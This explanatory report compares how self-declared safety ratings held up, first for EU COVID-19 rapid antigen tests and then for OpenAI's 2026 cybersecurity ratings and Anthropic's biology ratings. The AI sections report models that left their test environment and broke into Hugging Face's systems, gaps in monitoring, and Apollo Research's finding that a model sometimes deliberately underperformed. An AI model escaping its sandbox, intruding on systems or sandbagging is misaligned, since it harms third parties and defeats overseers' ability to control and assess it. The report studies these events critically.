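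The rules were stricter for self-tests for the public, because a notified body had to assess studies of lay people using them. But national authorities could waive this requirement during the emergency, for example by relying on results for the professional version of the same test.

A maker that self-declared a test for professional use had thus chosen the right legal category, as had the makers of most medical apps under the old device directive. The German laboratories measured how well the tests worked.

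### Fifty samples

The German health ministry had leverage because it decided which tests the health system would pay for. *Comparative sensitivity evaluation for 122 CE-marked rapid diagnostic tests* (Scheiblauer, Filomena and colleagues, 2021) describes the ministry's two conditions. First, the maker had to document that its test detected more than 80 percent of infected patients in the first week of symptoms, with a specificity above 97 percent. BfArM, the federal device regulator, then put the test on a list of reimbursable products. Second, to stay on the list, the test had to pass the laboratory comparison if the institute selected it.

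The laboratories mixed material from up to ten patients' swabs into each sample, made 50 such samples and froze them in small portions. They measured the amount of virus in each by PCR, a laboratory method that copies genetic material and roughly doubles it with every cycle. A sample that needs fewer cycles contains more virus. In this panel, 25 cycles corresponded to about a million copies of the virus's genetic material per millilitre. A sample that needed 30 cycles had gone through five more doublings, so it contained about a thirtieth as much:

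1,000,000 ÷ 2⁵ ≈ 31,000

For each product, technicians soaked up part of every sample with the maker's swab and then followed the instructions. Two technicians read each result independently. If they disagreed, the laboratories counted the result as positive, which favoured the maker.

To pass, a test had to detect at least 75 percent of the samples with a very high viral load, meaning 25 cycles or fewer. That meant 14 of the 18 such samples in the original panel, or 13 of 17 after the team replaced part of it. The team chose this group because samples with that much virus are the most likely to be infectious. The standard was lenient enough that two tests passed without detecting any of the samples with less virus.

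### 96 passes and 26 failures

Of the 122 tests, 96 passed and 26 (21 percent) failed. Fifty-eight tests detected every sample with a very high viral load, and the best four also detected 96 percent of the samples with the next-highest load. The tests that failed detected between 0 and 67 percent of the samples with a very high load.

Four products scored 0 percent. Two of them detected nothing. The *Author's correction for Euro Surveill. 2021;26(44)* (2022) reports that the other two reacted to every sample, including the virus-free controls, so their results were equally useless.

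The failure rate depends on where the laboratories drew the line, and the published scores show by how much.

| Minimum detection at very high viral load | Tests that fail | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17 | 14% |
| 75% (the criterion used) | 26 | 21% |
| 90% | 47 | 39% |

Chance also affects whether tests near the pass mark pass or fail, because 17 or 18 samples are not many. A test that truly detects 85 percent of such samples would fail about one time in ten by missing five or more out of 17. But chance cannot plausibly explain most of the failures, since 17 of the 26 failing tests scored below 50 percent.

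### What the makers had claimed

Nearly all the makers stated in their instructions that their tests had a sensitivity above 90 percent. Scheiblauer and colleagues do not list the individual claims, but *Accuracy of package inserts that accompany SARS-CoV-2 rapid antigen tests* (Bigio, MacLean and colleagues, 2023) collects them for 22 products. It compares each claim with the pooled results of independent studies in a Cochrane Review, a type of systematic review known for strict methods. The comparison includes only studies that followed the maker's instructions and, for sensitivity, only patients with symptoms. Both restrictions should have helped the makers.

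The makers' figures averaged 91 percent and the independent ones 79 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. About a dozen of the products also appear in the German comparison. Five of them illustrate how much the measures can differ:

| Test | Maker's claim | Independent patient studies | German samples with very high load | German result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coris Respi-Strip | 79% | 34% | 33% | Fail |
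| RapiGEN Biocredit | 86% | 66% | 17% | Fail |
| Precision Biosensor Exdia | 94% | 52% | 100% | Pass |
| Sugentech SGTi-flex | 92% | 53% | 100% | Pass |
| SD Biosensor Standard Q | 84% | 84% | 89% | Pass |

A test could pass in Germany and still be less accurate than its maker claimed. The Exdia and Sugentech tests detected every sample with a very high viral load, but in independent studies they detected only about half of the infected patients, many of whom presumably had less virus. The estimate for each test comes from a single study with fewer than 100 infected people. Standard Q performed almost exactly as its maker claimed, so not every claim was inflated.

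For 12 of the 22 products, the maker claimed a significantly higher sensitivity than the independent estimate, and no maker claimed a significantly lower one. This is better evidence that makers tend to err in their own favour than the export cases provide, because the comparison would also have revealed makers that understated their tests' performance. For specificity, three claims were significantly too high and two were significantly too low.

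A maker can report its study truthfully and still give buyers too favorable an impression of its test. Scheiblauer and colleagues suspect that makers tested few samples or picked ones that were strongly positive. Bigio and colleagues add that makers' studies often come from a single site and may compare very ill patients with healthy people, which makes any test look better. Buyers often couldn't check for these problems. Bigio and colleagues cite an earlier survey of tests on the German list, which found that two-thirds of the inserts didn't describe the study's design.

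The independent figures have weaknesses too. Nine of the 22 come from a single study each, and 93 percent of the studies in the Cochrane Review had a high risk of bias in at least one respect. Later variants of the virus may also explain some of the gap.

### What a failure proves

The 21 percent is a rate based on a known number of products and independent measurements. It can't show what share of makers made a false declaration, because the EU had set no minimum sensitivity when they declared their tests. The German team chose its 75 percent threshold partly because early results showed that it separated better tests from worse ones, so makers could hardly have known about it in advance.

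A low score does not directly refute a claim of 90 percent, because the claim came from the maker's own patients and the score came from frozen, pooled samples. The technicians also departed slightly from the instructions by soaking the swabs in liquid, as they had to, instead of swabbing a patient's nose. The laboratories did not check whether results varied between batches, so a good product could have failed because of one bad batch. That might help explain why the Biocredit test did so much worse in Germany than in the patient studies.

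To get onto the German list, however, each maker had also declared, with documentation, that its test met the national minimum of detecting 80 percent of patients in their first week of symptoms. These patients usually carry a lot of virus, so a test that detects 12 percent of the samples with the highest loads is very unlikely to meet that minimum. For the worst products, the German results cast serious doubt on what the makers had told the authorities, though they don't show whether any maker knowingly gave false information.

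The rate may not hold for the whole European market either. The laboratories chose products from the German list, which required makers to document decent results, so tests that were not on the list may have been worse. The team also tried to test each original product only once, although distributors sold many of them under several names. The failure rate per product is therefore a poor guide to how many of the tests people used were bad.

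The comparison also focused on missed infections rather than false positives. The Health Security Committee's *The EU common list of COVID-19 rapid antigen tests* (2022) cautioned governments about issuing recovery certificates based on certain tests that only the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut had evaluated, because the institute had not measured their specificity. A test that gave too many false positives could therefore have passed.

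### Later measurements

By 14 December 2021 the institute had evaluated 245 tests, of which 199 had passed and 46 (19 percent) had failed, according to the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut's *SARS-CoV-2 Antigen Tests Suitable for Detecting Omicron Infection*. If the total includes all of the first 122, then 20 of the next 123 (16 percent) failed. The small improvement could easily be chance, and the later group included some products without a CE mark. Because the same institute used a similar panel, the later figures extend the first result more than they replicate it.

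Scheiblauer and colleagues report that their rankings often agreed with those of other teams, which had compared fewer tests on patient samples. *Rapid comparative evaluation of SARS-CoV-2 rapid point-of-care antigen tests* (Denzler, Jacobs and colleagues, Heidelberg University, 2022) describes a quick method for spotting poor products using reference samples of high, medium and low viral load. Such methods require testing every product on the same samples, which may be harder to arrange for AI capabilities.

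The gap between claims and independent results also appeared in Australia, where tests needed the regulator's approval. The systematic review *COVID‐19 rapid antigen tests approved for self‐testing in Australia* found independent sensitivities 8 to 88 percentage points below the makers' figures, which the regulator had published on its website. In the group of 22 tests where Bigio and colleagues found their gap, 17 had either US emergency authorisation or a place on the EU's common list. Inflated claims are therefore not limited to self-declared tests, and an authority that relies on the maker's own study can approve a product without correcting them.

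### From declaration to outside review

The first consequence of failing was the loss of public funding in Germany. The institute published every result and reported failures to BfArM, which removed those tests from the reimbursement list. Removal did not in itself withdraw the CE mark, so the maker could still legally sell the test.

The EU then set the missing minimum in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1107* (2022). A rapid antigen test must detect more than 80 percent of infected people in their first week of symptoms, compared with PCR, in a sample of at least 100. It must also give a negative result for more than 98 percent of at least 300 uninfected people. Makers may not preselect the positive samples and must show how much virus those samples contained, which addresses the practice the German team suspected. Makers could follow these specifications voluntarily for two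 years before they became mandatory in July 2024.

A larger change began in 2017, when the EU adopted a new diagnostics regulation, so the German study did not cause it. The regulation replaced the directive on 26 May 2022 and uses general rules to sort products into four classes, from A to D. Tests for a new disease no longer start in the lowest tier just because nobody has added the disease to a list. BSI's *Classification of IVDs* estimates that 80 to 90 percent of diagnostics lose the option of self-certification. BSI is a notified body and gains business from the change.

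COVID-19 tests went straight to class D. The European Medicines Agency explains that MDCG, the member states' coordination group, considered the disease life-threatening and likely to spread. Tests in this class require a notified body, and an EU reference laboratory also tests the product and checks that batches are consistent.

There seems to be no comparable failure rate for tests certified after makers needed a notified body, so it is unclear whether fewer of them failed. Germany switched to the EU's common list of tests at the end of June 2022, and the Paul-Ehrlich-Institut announced in *Information on Which Rapid Antigen Tests for the Direct Detection* (2022) that it was discontinuing its own comparison table. The best available measurement of self-declared tests therefore ended about a month after self-declaration did.

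The tests have since moved back to lower risk classes. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) published expert advice that the virus no longer posed a life-threatening risk with significant mortality for the general European population. MDCG revised its guidance two months later. MedTech Europe's *The Medical Device Coordination Group In Vitro Diagnostic Medical Devices Classification Guidance* (2025) summarises the revision, which puts self-tests in class C and most other tests in class B.

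In *Considerations for conformity assessments done by (IVD) Notified Bodies* (2025), Team-NB, the association of notified bodies, asks each maker that reclassifies a test to justify the new class and submit it for review. But once a test leaves class D, the extra oversight by reference laboratories stops. The common specifications, including the 80 percent minimum, were written for class D products, so it is doubtful whether they still bind most COVID-19 tests. A notified body still reviews the maker's evidence, but no EU laboratory has to run the test on its own samples, as the German laboratories did when they found the 26 failures.

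## OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings in 2026

The German laboratories could check a manufacturer's claim by testing whether a sample contained the virus, but nobody can check a rating of an AI model's hacking ability so directly. In 2026 OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings led to two public disputes, and much of the argument in both was about what OpenAI's own rules meant.

Critics of a rating may argue that the developer rated the model wrongly, that it rated the model correctly but left out the safeguards the rating requires, or that the threshold is too vague for informed people to agree on whether a model has crossed it. Better tests can correct a wrong rating and enforcement can deal with missing safeguards, but a vague threshold has to be rewritten.

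### GPT-5.3-Codex: High without definitive evidence

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", by automating either whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

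OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a document describing the new model's tests and safeguards, states that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached High in cybersecurity but could not rule it out. OpenAI therefore rated the model High as a precaution, an approach it already used in biology. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left out this caveat when he called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (quoted in Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*).

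OpenAI had studied past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each required three skills. It used one test for each.

| Test | Skill | GPT-5.3-Codex against its predecessor | A weakness OpenAI acknowledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional hacking puzzles | Finding and exploiting flaws | About equal | Isolated tasks with set solutions |
| CVE-Bench | Consistency | 90% against 87% | Covers only web applications |
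| Cyber Range | Complete operations | 80% against 53% | No defenders who might interrupt |

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three tests, which OpenAI considered necessary but not sufficient for a High rating. Its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, had fallen short on consistency. If that result was based on CVE-Bench, the pass mark lay between the two models' scores, which were three percentage points apart, or about three of the 102 runs (34 challenges, three attempts each). The improvement on Cyber Range, from 8 of 15 scenarios to 12, is more convincing, though a model needed only one success in 16 trials to pass a scenario.

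Outside tests of GPT-5.3-Codex had mixed results. The security firm Irregular found that it succeeded in 86 percent of simulated network attacks, compared with 100 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking, an older OpenAI model. On a separate benchmark of multi-stage operations, GPT-5.3-Codex solved nothing. The High rating may therefore have been an over-classification. Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed full access for developers and required frequent users of the riskier functions to verify their identity. Of the three possible complaints, the claim that the rating was wrong fits this case least well, and the critics did not make it.

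### What "in conjunction with" applies to

OpenAI had added safeguards against malicious users of GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework also calls for safeguards against a misaligned model, meaning one that might deceive people, hide its abilities or sabotage safety work. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's answer that these were required only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card.

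Three passages of the framework bear on the dispute.

| Where it stands | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Risks of High cyber capability | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to bypass OpenAI's controls could compromise its handling of all other risks |
| Safeguards for High cyber capability | Safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" |
| Entry on long-range autonomy, in a list of less developed risk categories | A misalignment safeguards report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category |

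OpenAI relied on wording in the description of the risk, but the list of safeguards contains no condition about autonomy, which favours the Midas Project's position. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the documents did not look ambiguous to him.

OpenAI's reading has some basis, though. The other cyber risk listed at the High level comes from malicious people, so misalignment safeguards could address only the risk that involves long-range autonomy. The third passage appears to require a report for every High model, including those rated High only in biology. But it is in the entry on autonomy, under the heading "Potential response", so OpenAI could argue that it applies only to models with that ability.

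Another part of the framework makes OpenAI's position harder to defend. It lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments the company might use to show that its safeguards against a misaligned model are good enough. On that approach, OpenAI would demonstrate a lack of autonomy in the safeguards report, so it would be odd if that lack also removed the need for the report.

The Midas Project's case also has a gap, because the safeguards are for large-scale internal deployment and the group complained about a public release. The allegation depends on a separate fact, that OpenAI's own engineers were using a new coding model on a large scale, which may well be true.

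### Two standards of proof

Even on OpenAI's reading of the framework, GPT-5.3-Codex had to lack long-range autonomy, which the framework defines as the ability to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI told Fortune that the model "did not demonstrate" this ability in proxy tests and that experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy.

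The Midas Project replied that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI's system card describes the Cyber Range results as "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy". The evidence was at best inconclusive, because an improvement doesn't prove that the model had reached the level in the definition, and the model's failure on Irregular's multi-stage benchmark supports OpenAI.

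OpenAI treated the model as High in hacking because it could not rule that level out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because its tests had not demonstrated it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as about hacking, even its own reading of the framework would have required the misalignment safeguards.

Tests by Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, gave some reason for caution. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.88 out of 1 on a test of its ability to sabotage AI research when told to, compared with 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. Apollo also found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about its abilities, although its overall rate of covert deception was low.

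OpenAI clarified its rule in the same document in which it relied on the clarification, whereas an exporter cannot amend the control list in the paperwork for a shipment. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release. The timing alone is weak evidence of a self-serving reading, because OpenAI had never before rated a model High in cybersecurity and this particular rule had not come up. FLIR, by contrast, was replacing an existing arrangement when it negotiated its collaboration fee.

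### A law that enforces the company's own rules

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in force since January 2026, gives this question of wording legal consequences because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. It also prohibits misleading statements about compliance. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size and far below the $252.5 million Applied Materials paid over its exports.

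Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, told Fortune that the alleged breach was "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little. A developer may choose its own safety plan and change it when needed, provided it follows the plan and is honest about it. However, a developer that worries about penalties has a reason to write a vague plan, because precise commitments are easier to enforce.

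It has also become less clear which document the duty covers. In February, Nolan described OpenAI's safety commitments as legally binding in California. In May, OpenAI published a separate document on legal compliance and wrote that the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond current law. By July, Fortune was calling the Preparedness Framework a voluntary commitment. If only the newer document counts under SB 53, OpenAI might be able to break a promise in the Preparedness Framework without violating that law.

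The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. No public enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex seems to have followed.

### July: had a model reached Critical?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models had left their test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's later technical report, the models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released and rated High, and a more capable research prototype, which carried out most of the break-in.

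Several outside experts thought this met the framework's definition of Critical. A model can reach that level in either of two ways:

- Without human intervention, it can write working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for many well-defended critical systems in real use. (A zero-day exploit takes advantage of a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.)
- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when somebody gives it only a general goal.

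*AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) quotes three of these experts. Johnston thought the models passed the threshold on a plain reading of the definition, because they had operated independently over a weekend and used previously unknown flaws. Calvin said the internal model looked "awfully like" it met the Critical criteria. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if the incident did not count as Critical, OpenAI needed to explain much more about how the threshold worked.

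Johnston also pointed to the phrase "of all severity levels", which left the most room for doubt. The flaws in this incident may not have included the most serious kind, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. The word "many" raises a similar problem, since a break-in at one company, however serious, is weak evidence of how many other systems a model could defeat.

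Neither phrase appears in the second route, so the experts' case is stronger there. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, so they did not need detailed instructions. People could still dispute whether the strategy was "novel" and whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target. OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks, but that is no reason to discount the result, because under the framework testers are supposed to measure what a model can do when it hardly ever refuses.

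### The missing rating

OpenAI did not tell Fortune whether the models had met the Critical standard. A spokesperson said the company would publish a technical report after a review. In its July disclosure, OpenAI had also promised to take the completed review to its Safety Advisory Group under the Preparedness Framework.

On 7 August, OpenAI wrote that its previous models, "including GPT‑5.6‑Sol", had been at High rather than Critical, but it did not name the research prototype. The technical report, published on 26 August, has chapters on the incident, lessons for security and alignment, and OpenAI's plans, but none on the prototype's rating. In the report, OpenAI describes the prototype as internal and not intended for release.

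The only later evidence is indirect. The GPT-6 Astra system card calls Astra "our first model to reach the Critical level" in cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2026), and OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved in the July incident. OpenAI must therefore have either decided that the prototype fell short of Critical or never formally rated it.

The framework makes the second possibility plausible. It mainly covers models that OpenAI plans to deploy, including important agents that only its own staff use. A version still in development is covered if OpenAI forecasts that it could pose a severe risk, and the Safety Advisory Group decides doubtful cases. A prototype that nobody plans to release could easily be missed. Yet the duties for a Critical rating begin during development, and OpenAI can't know whether they apply unless somebody rates the model. If nobody did, the fault was omitted classification,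 as with the Japanese exporters who never checked the control list.

### How OpenAI applied the threshold to Astra

Astra's rating gives some idea of how OpenAI interprets Critical. The model scored 100 percent on a public benchmark for developing exploits, but OpenAI worried that the answers had leaked into the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led tests, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

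That is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but it does not clearly meet every term of the first route, because a browser and an operating system are hardly "many" systems. OpenAI's 1 September announcement of the designation reproduced the full definition, but its one-sentence summary left out "of all severity levels" and replaced "without human intervention" with "without a person guiding each step". OpenAI seems to have applied the threshold's general meaning rather than its strictest wording. The same approach might also have put the July prototype at Critical, and OpenAI has published no comparison of the two.

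A strict reading would make the level almost unreachable. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an earlier critique of the 2025 text, called the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high".

The timing of the designation also matters because OpenAI must halt development at Critical. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High simply because it could not rule High out. On 7 August it could not rule out Critical for Astra, but it paused only the work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development, as the framework required, but the framework uses the word "halt".

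OpenAI restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it on 3 September. The company already believed its safeguards were adequate when it made the rating official, so the designation itself did not stop training or release.

This may still have complied with the framework, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified the safeguards, and the company had begun to set stricter controls by 7 August. The precautions were also expensive. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some training after the July incident and estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. But the framework is unclear about whether the duty to halt begins when the company suspects that a model is Critical or when it confirms that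 the model is. A developer that can choose when to rate its own model has some control over when the duty begins.

### Safeguards that were missing in July

GPT-5.6 Sol was already rated High, so the February argument about misalignment safeguards applied to it whatever the prototype's correct rating. OpenAI's earlier defence, that its model lacked long-range autonomy, no longer worked because these models had operated independently for days. Johnston asked Fortune where the safeguards were now.

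OpenAI's account supports much of this criticism. The company acknowledged in August that its monitoring had not covered all training and other runs in which models used tools. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. In one case, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff linked it to a cybersecurity test but advised that the test could continue.

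OpenAI later concluded from retrospective tests that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the incident. It had evidently not applied them to its own testing. OpenAI had a good reason to switch off refusals, since testers cannot measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to. That reason does not apply to monitoring, because monitoring a test does not have to lower the model's score.

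OpenAI might still argue that a test run is not a "large-scale internal deployment". The wording allows that reading, but it would exempt some of the riskiest uses of a High model from the rule. When OpenAI later simulated the conditions of the original test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to reach off-limits systems in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did.

The complaint about missing safeguards is therefore the best supported of the three about July. The safeguards also mattered more in practice than the rating. If OpenAI had monitored its tests as closely as its products, it might well have stopped the models early, even with the prototype wrongly rated High or not rated at all.

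### California's lawsuit and the unrevised framework

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the incident in August. He served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

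The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* opens by alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The allegations concern safeguards and public assurances, and no court has ruled on them. The title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance but not SB 53. The state could still rely on SB 53, because the unfair competition law allows it to sue over breaches of other laws.

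SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that developers must tell the state only about incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes safety tests of this kind. The state and the company also disagree about who discovered the break-in. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of it from a Hugging Face warning. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and contacted Hugging Face itself. In both accounts, the attack had ended days before OpenAI discovered it.

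In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an outside group found the alleged breach by comparing two documents OpenAI had published. Outsiders could do this because the dispute was about safeguards and wording. They could not have checked the rating itself this way, and the July prototype had no published rating to check.

OpenAI wrote in the 2025 Preparedness Framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical. Astra has since passed that level, but as of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite it promised in August. The passages on autonomy and severity that caused the two disputes therefore still apply to OpenAI's next model.

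## Biology ratings when tests cannot rule danger out

OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex High in hacking because it could not rule that level out. Anthropic had made a similar decision about biological weapons nine months earlier. These precautionary ratings differ from the export cases, where the errors always favoured the firm that made them. But a developer gives up little by choosing a higher rating if the safeguards are ready and cheap, so Anthropic's decisions are more revealing where a higher rating would have been a greater burden.

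### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which it had never used before. Its policy required them for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them.

Under the policy, that uncertainty was enough to require the stronger safeguards, which applied unless Anthropic had determined that a model was far enough below the threshold. Under export rules, by contrast, an exporter who searches the control list badly ends up classifying the item as EAR99, the lowest category.

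Anthropic's *System card* (2025) reports evidence from knowledge tests, long virology tasks, experts who tried to get dangerous help from Opus 4, and trials with less specialised participants. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and those who could use Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those with only the internet. Anthropic did rule out the need for ASL-4, the next level of safeguards.

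The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision, as they do under the 2026 policy. *Claude Opus 4.6* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of a later model's documentation, describes the steps before that decision. One team at Anthropic tests the model, and a second team criticises the findings before they go to the officer and then the chief executive. Outside parties contribute, but the decision-makers all work for Anthropic.

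The main safeguard was a set of classifiers, programs that check requests and answers in real time and block dangerous ones. Anthropic expected them to require moderate extra computing and occasionally to block harmless questions. The company also tightened security against theft of the model, for example by limiting how fast data could leave its systems. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had begun preparing these measures before it needed them, so it had already incurred much of the cost when it had to rate Opus 4.

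### When it makes sense to rate up

A precautionary rating is worthwhile if

p × H > C

where p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, H is the harm the safeguards would avoid if it has, and C is the cost of the safeguards. Dividing C by H gives the break-even probability, above which the developer should rate up.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10 percent chance of being past the threshold. If it is, safeguards would lower the yearly chance of a $1 trillion attack by 0.2 percentage points, which is worth $2 billion a year. Given the 10 percent chance, the expected benefit of the safeguards is $200 million a year. If they cost $50 million, the developer should give the model the higher rating.

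| Invented case | Cost of rating up | Harm avoided, as the developer counts it | Break-even probability | Decision at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are ready | $50 million | $2 billion | 2.5% | Rate up |
| Higher rating delays the release | $1 billion | $2 billion | 50% | Keep the lower rating |
| Safeguards are ready, but the developer counts only a tenth of the harm | $50 million | $200 million | 25% | Keep the lower rating |

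The evidence about the model is the same in all three cases. The last case matters because most of the damage from an attack would fall on other people, so a company that considers only its own losses will choose the higher rating too rarely.

A developer can also add safeguards without changing the rating, as Anthropic later did, which breaks the rule's assumption that the two change together.

### A trial with 153 novices

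Someone who can write a good plan may not be able to carry it out in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested laboratory work directly. The study randomly assigned 153 novices either to use AI models from mid-2025 or to rely on the internet, and gave them tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. The two groups averaged only 4.3 and 4.6 out of 30 on an experience scale.

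AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core tasks. In the AI group, 5.2 percent (about four people) completed them, compared with 6.6 percent (about five people) in the internet group.

This is the best evidence so far that the Opus 4 rating may have been an over-classification, but it is not conclusive. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. If AI had doubled the completion rate from 6.6 to about 13 percent, a trial of this size would have detected the difference less than a third of the time. The AI group also did somewhat better on most individual tasks. In cell culture, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4,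 with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

The participants were also less skilled than some of the people Anthropic worries about, who might have a science degree and more time. And the trial provides little evidence about the stronger models of 2026.

A null result should still lower p. If it lowered p from 10 to 5 percent in the invented example, rating up would still be worthwhile with the safeguards ready, because the break-even probability in that case is 2.5 percent. A precautionary rating can therefore be sensible even if the model later turns out to have been below the threshold.

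### Claude Opus 5.5: still "treated as" past the threshold

By September 2026 Anthropic had two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop new types.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, mainly because it differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company had assessed three weeks earlier. The fuller evidence is in the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. These are the same model, but Mythos is for vetted organisations and Fable is the general version, with stricter safeguards.

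| Automated test of Mythos 5.1 | Relevant threshold | Result | Anthropic's mark for notable ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | 0.81 and 0.87 | Above 0.80 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.58 | 0.221, the experts' average |
| Designing DNA that passes suppliers' safety screening | CB-1 | Met all criteria for 1 of 10 pathogens | All 10 |
| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Above the 75th percentile of 57 people | 75th percentile |
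| Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | Better than a specialised program | The program's score |

Anthropic plans to drop the DNA test because a design that scores well might not work in reality. It concluded from the CB-1 results only that the model "may cross" that threshold, and wrote that it was difficult to be fully confident either way.

Sixteen months after Opus 4, Anthropic still had not settled whether its models were past the lower threshold. It has little reason to try, since its policy already has it apply the safeguards. The Mythos 5.1 card explains that Anthropic may spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold once the safeguards are in place. The CB-1 rating therefore shows which safeguards apply but is a poor guide to what the model can do, so it makes no sense to count it as a correct or incorrect classification.

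### Mythos 5.2 and the threshold for new weapons

Mythos 5.1 met Anthropic's threshold on both automated tests for CB-2. Anthropic considers these tests necessary but not sufficient, and it relied more on human experts, whose evidence was mixed.

Biology experts who tried to use the model for harmful projects gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for usefulness, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Of three chemistry experts, two compared it to a knowledgeable specialist and one gave it zero. No expert has yet judged any Anthropic model comparable to a world-leading expert, which is roughly what CB-2 requires.

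A planning exercise was less reassuring. Five biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams included plant disease specialists, and the other three had generalists. The graders could not reliably tell the specialists' work from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Anthropic accepted that generalists had largely closed the gap in this exercise. That is close to what CB-2 covers, although the exercise was defensive and produced only a plan.

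Anthropic judged that the way the model failed counted against CB-2. The model presented overly optimistic plans, gave guesses as if they were firm estimates, sometimes misrepresented published findings and rarely had new ideas. Anthropic held its conclusion "with some uncertainty", partly because the experts had mostly used an earlier version in which these faults may have been worse. If they were, the tests understated the model's capabilities.

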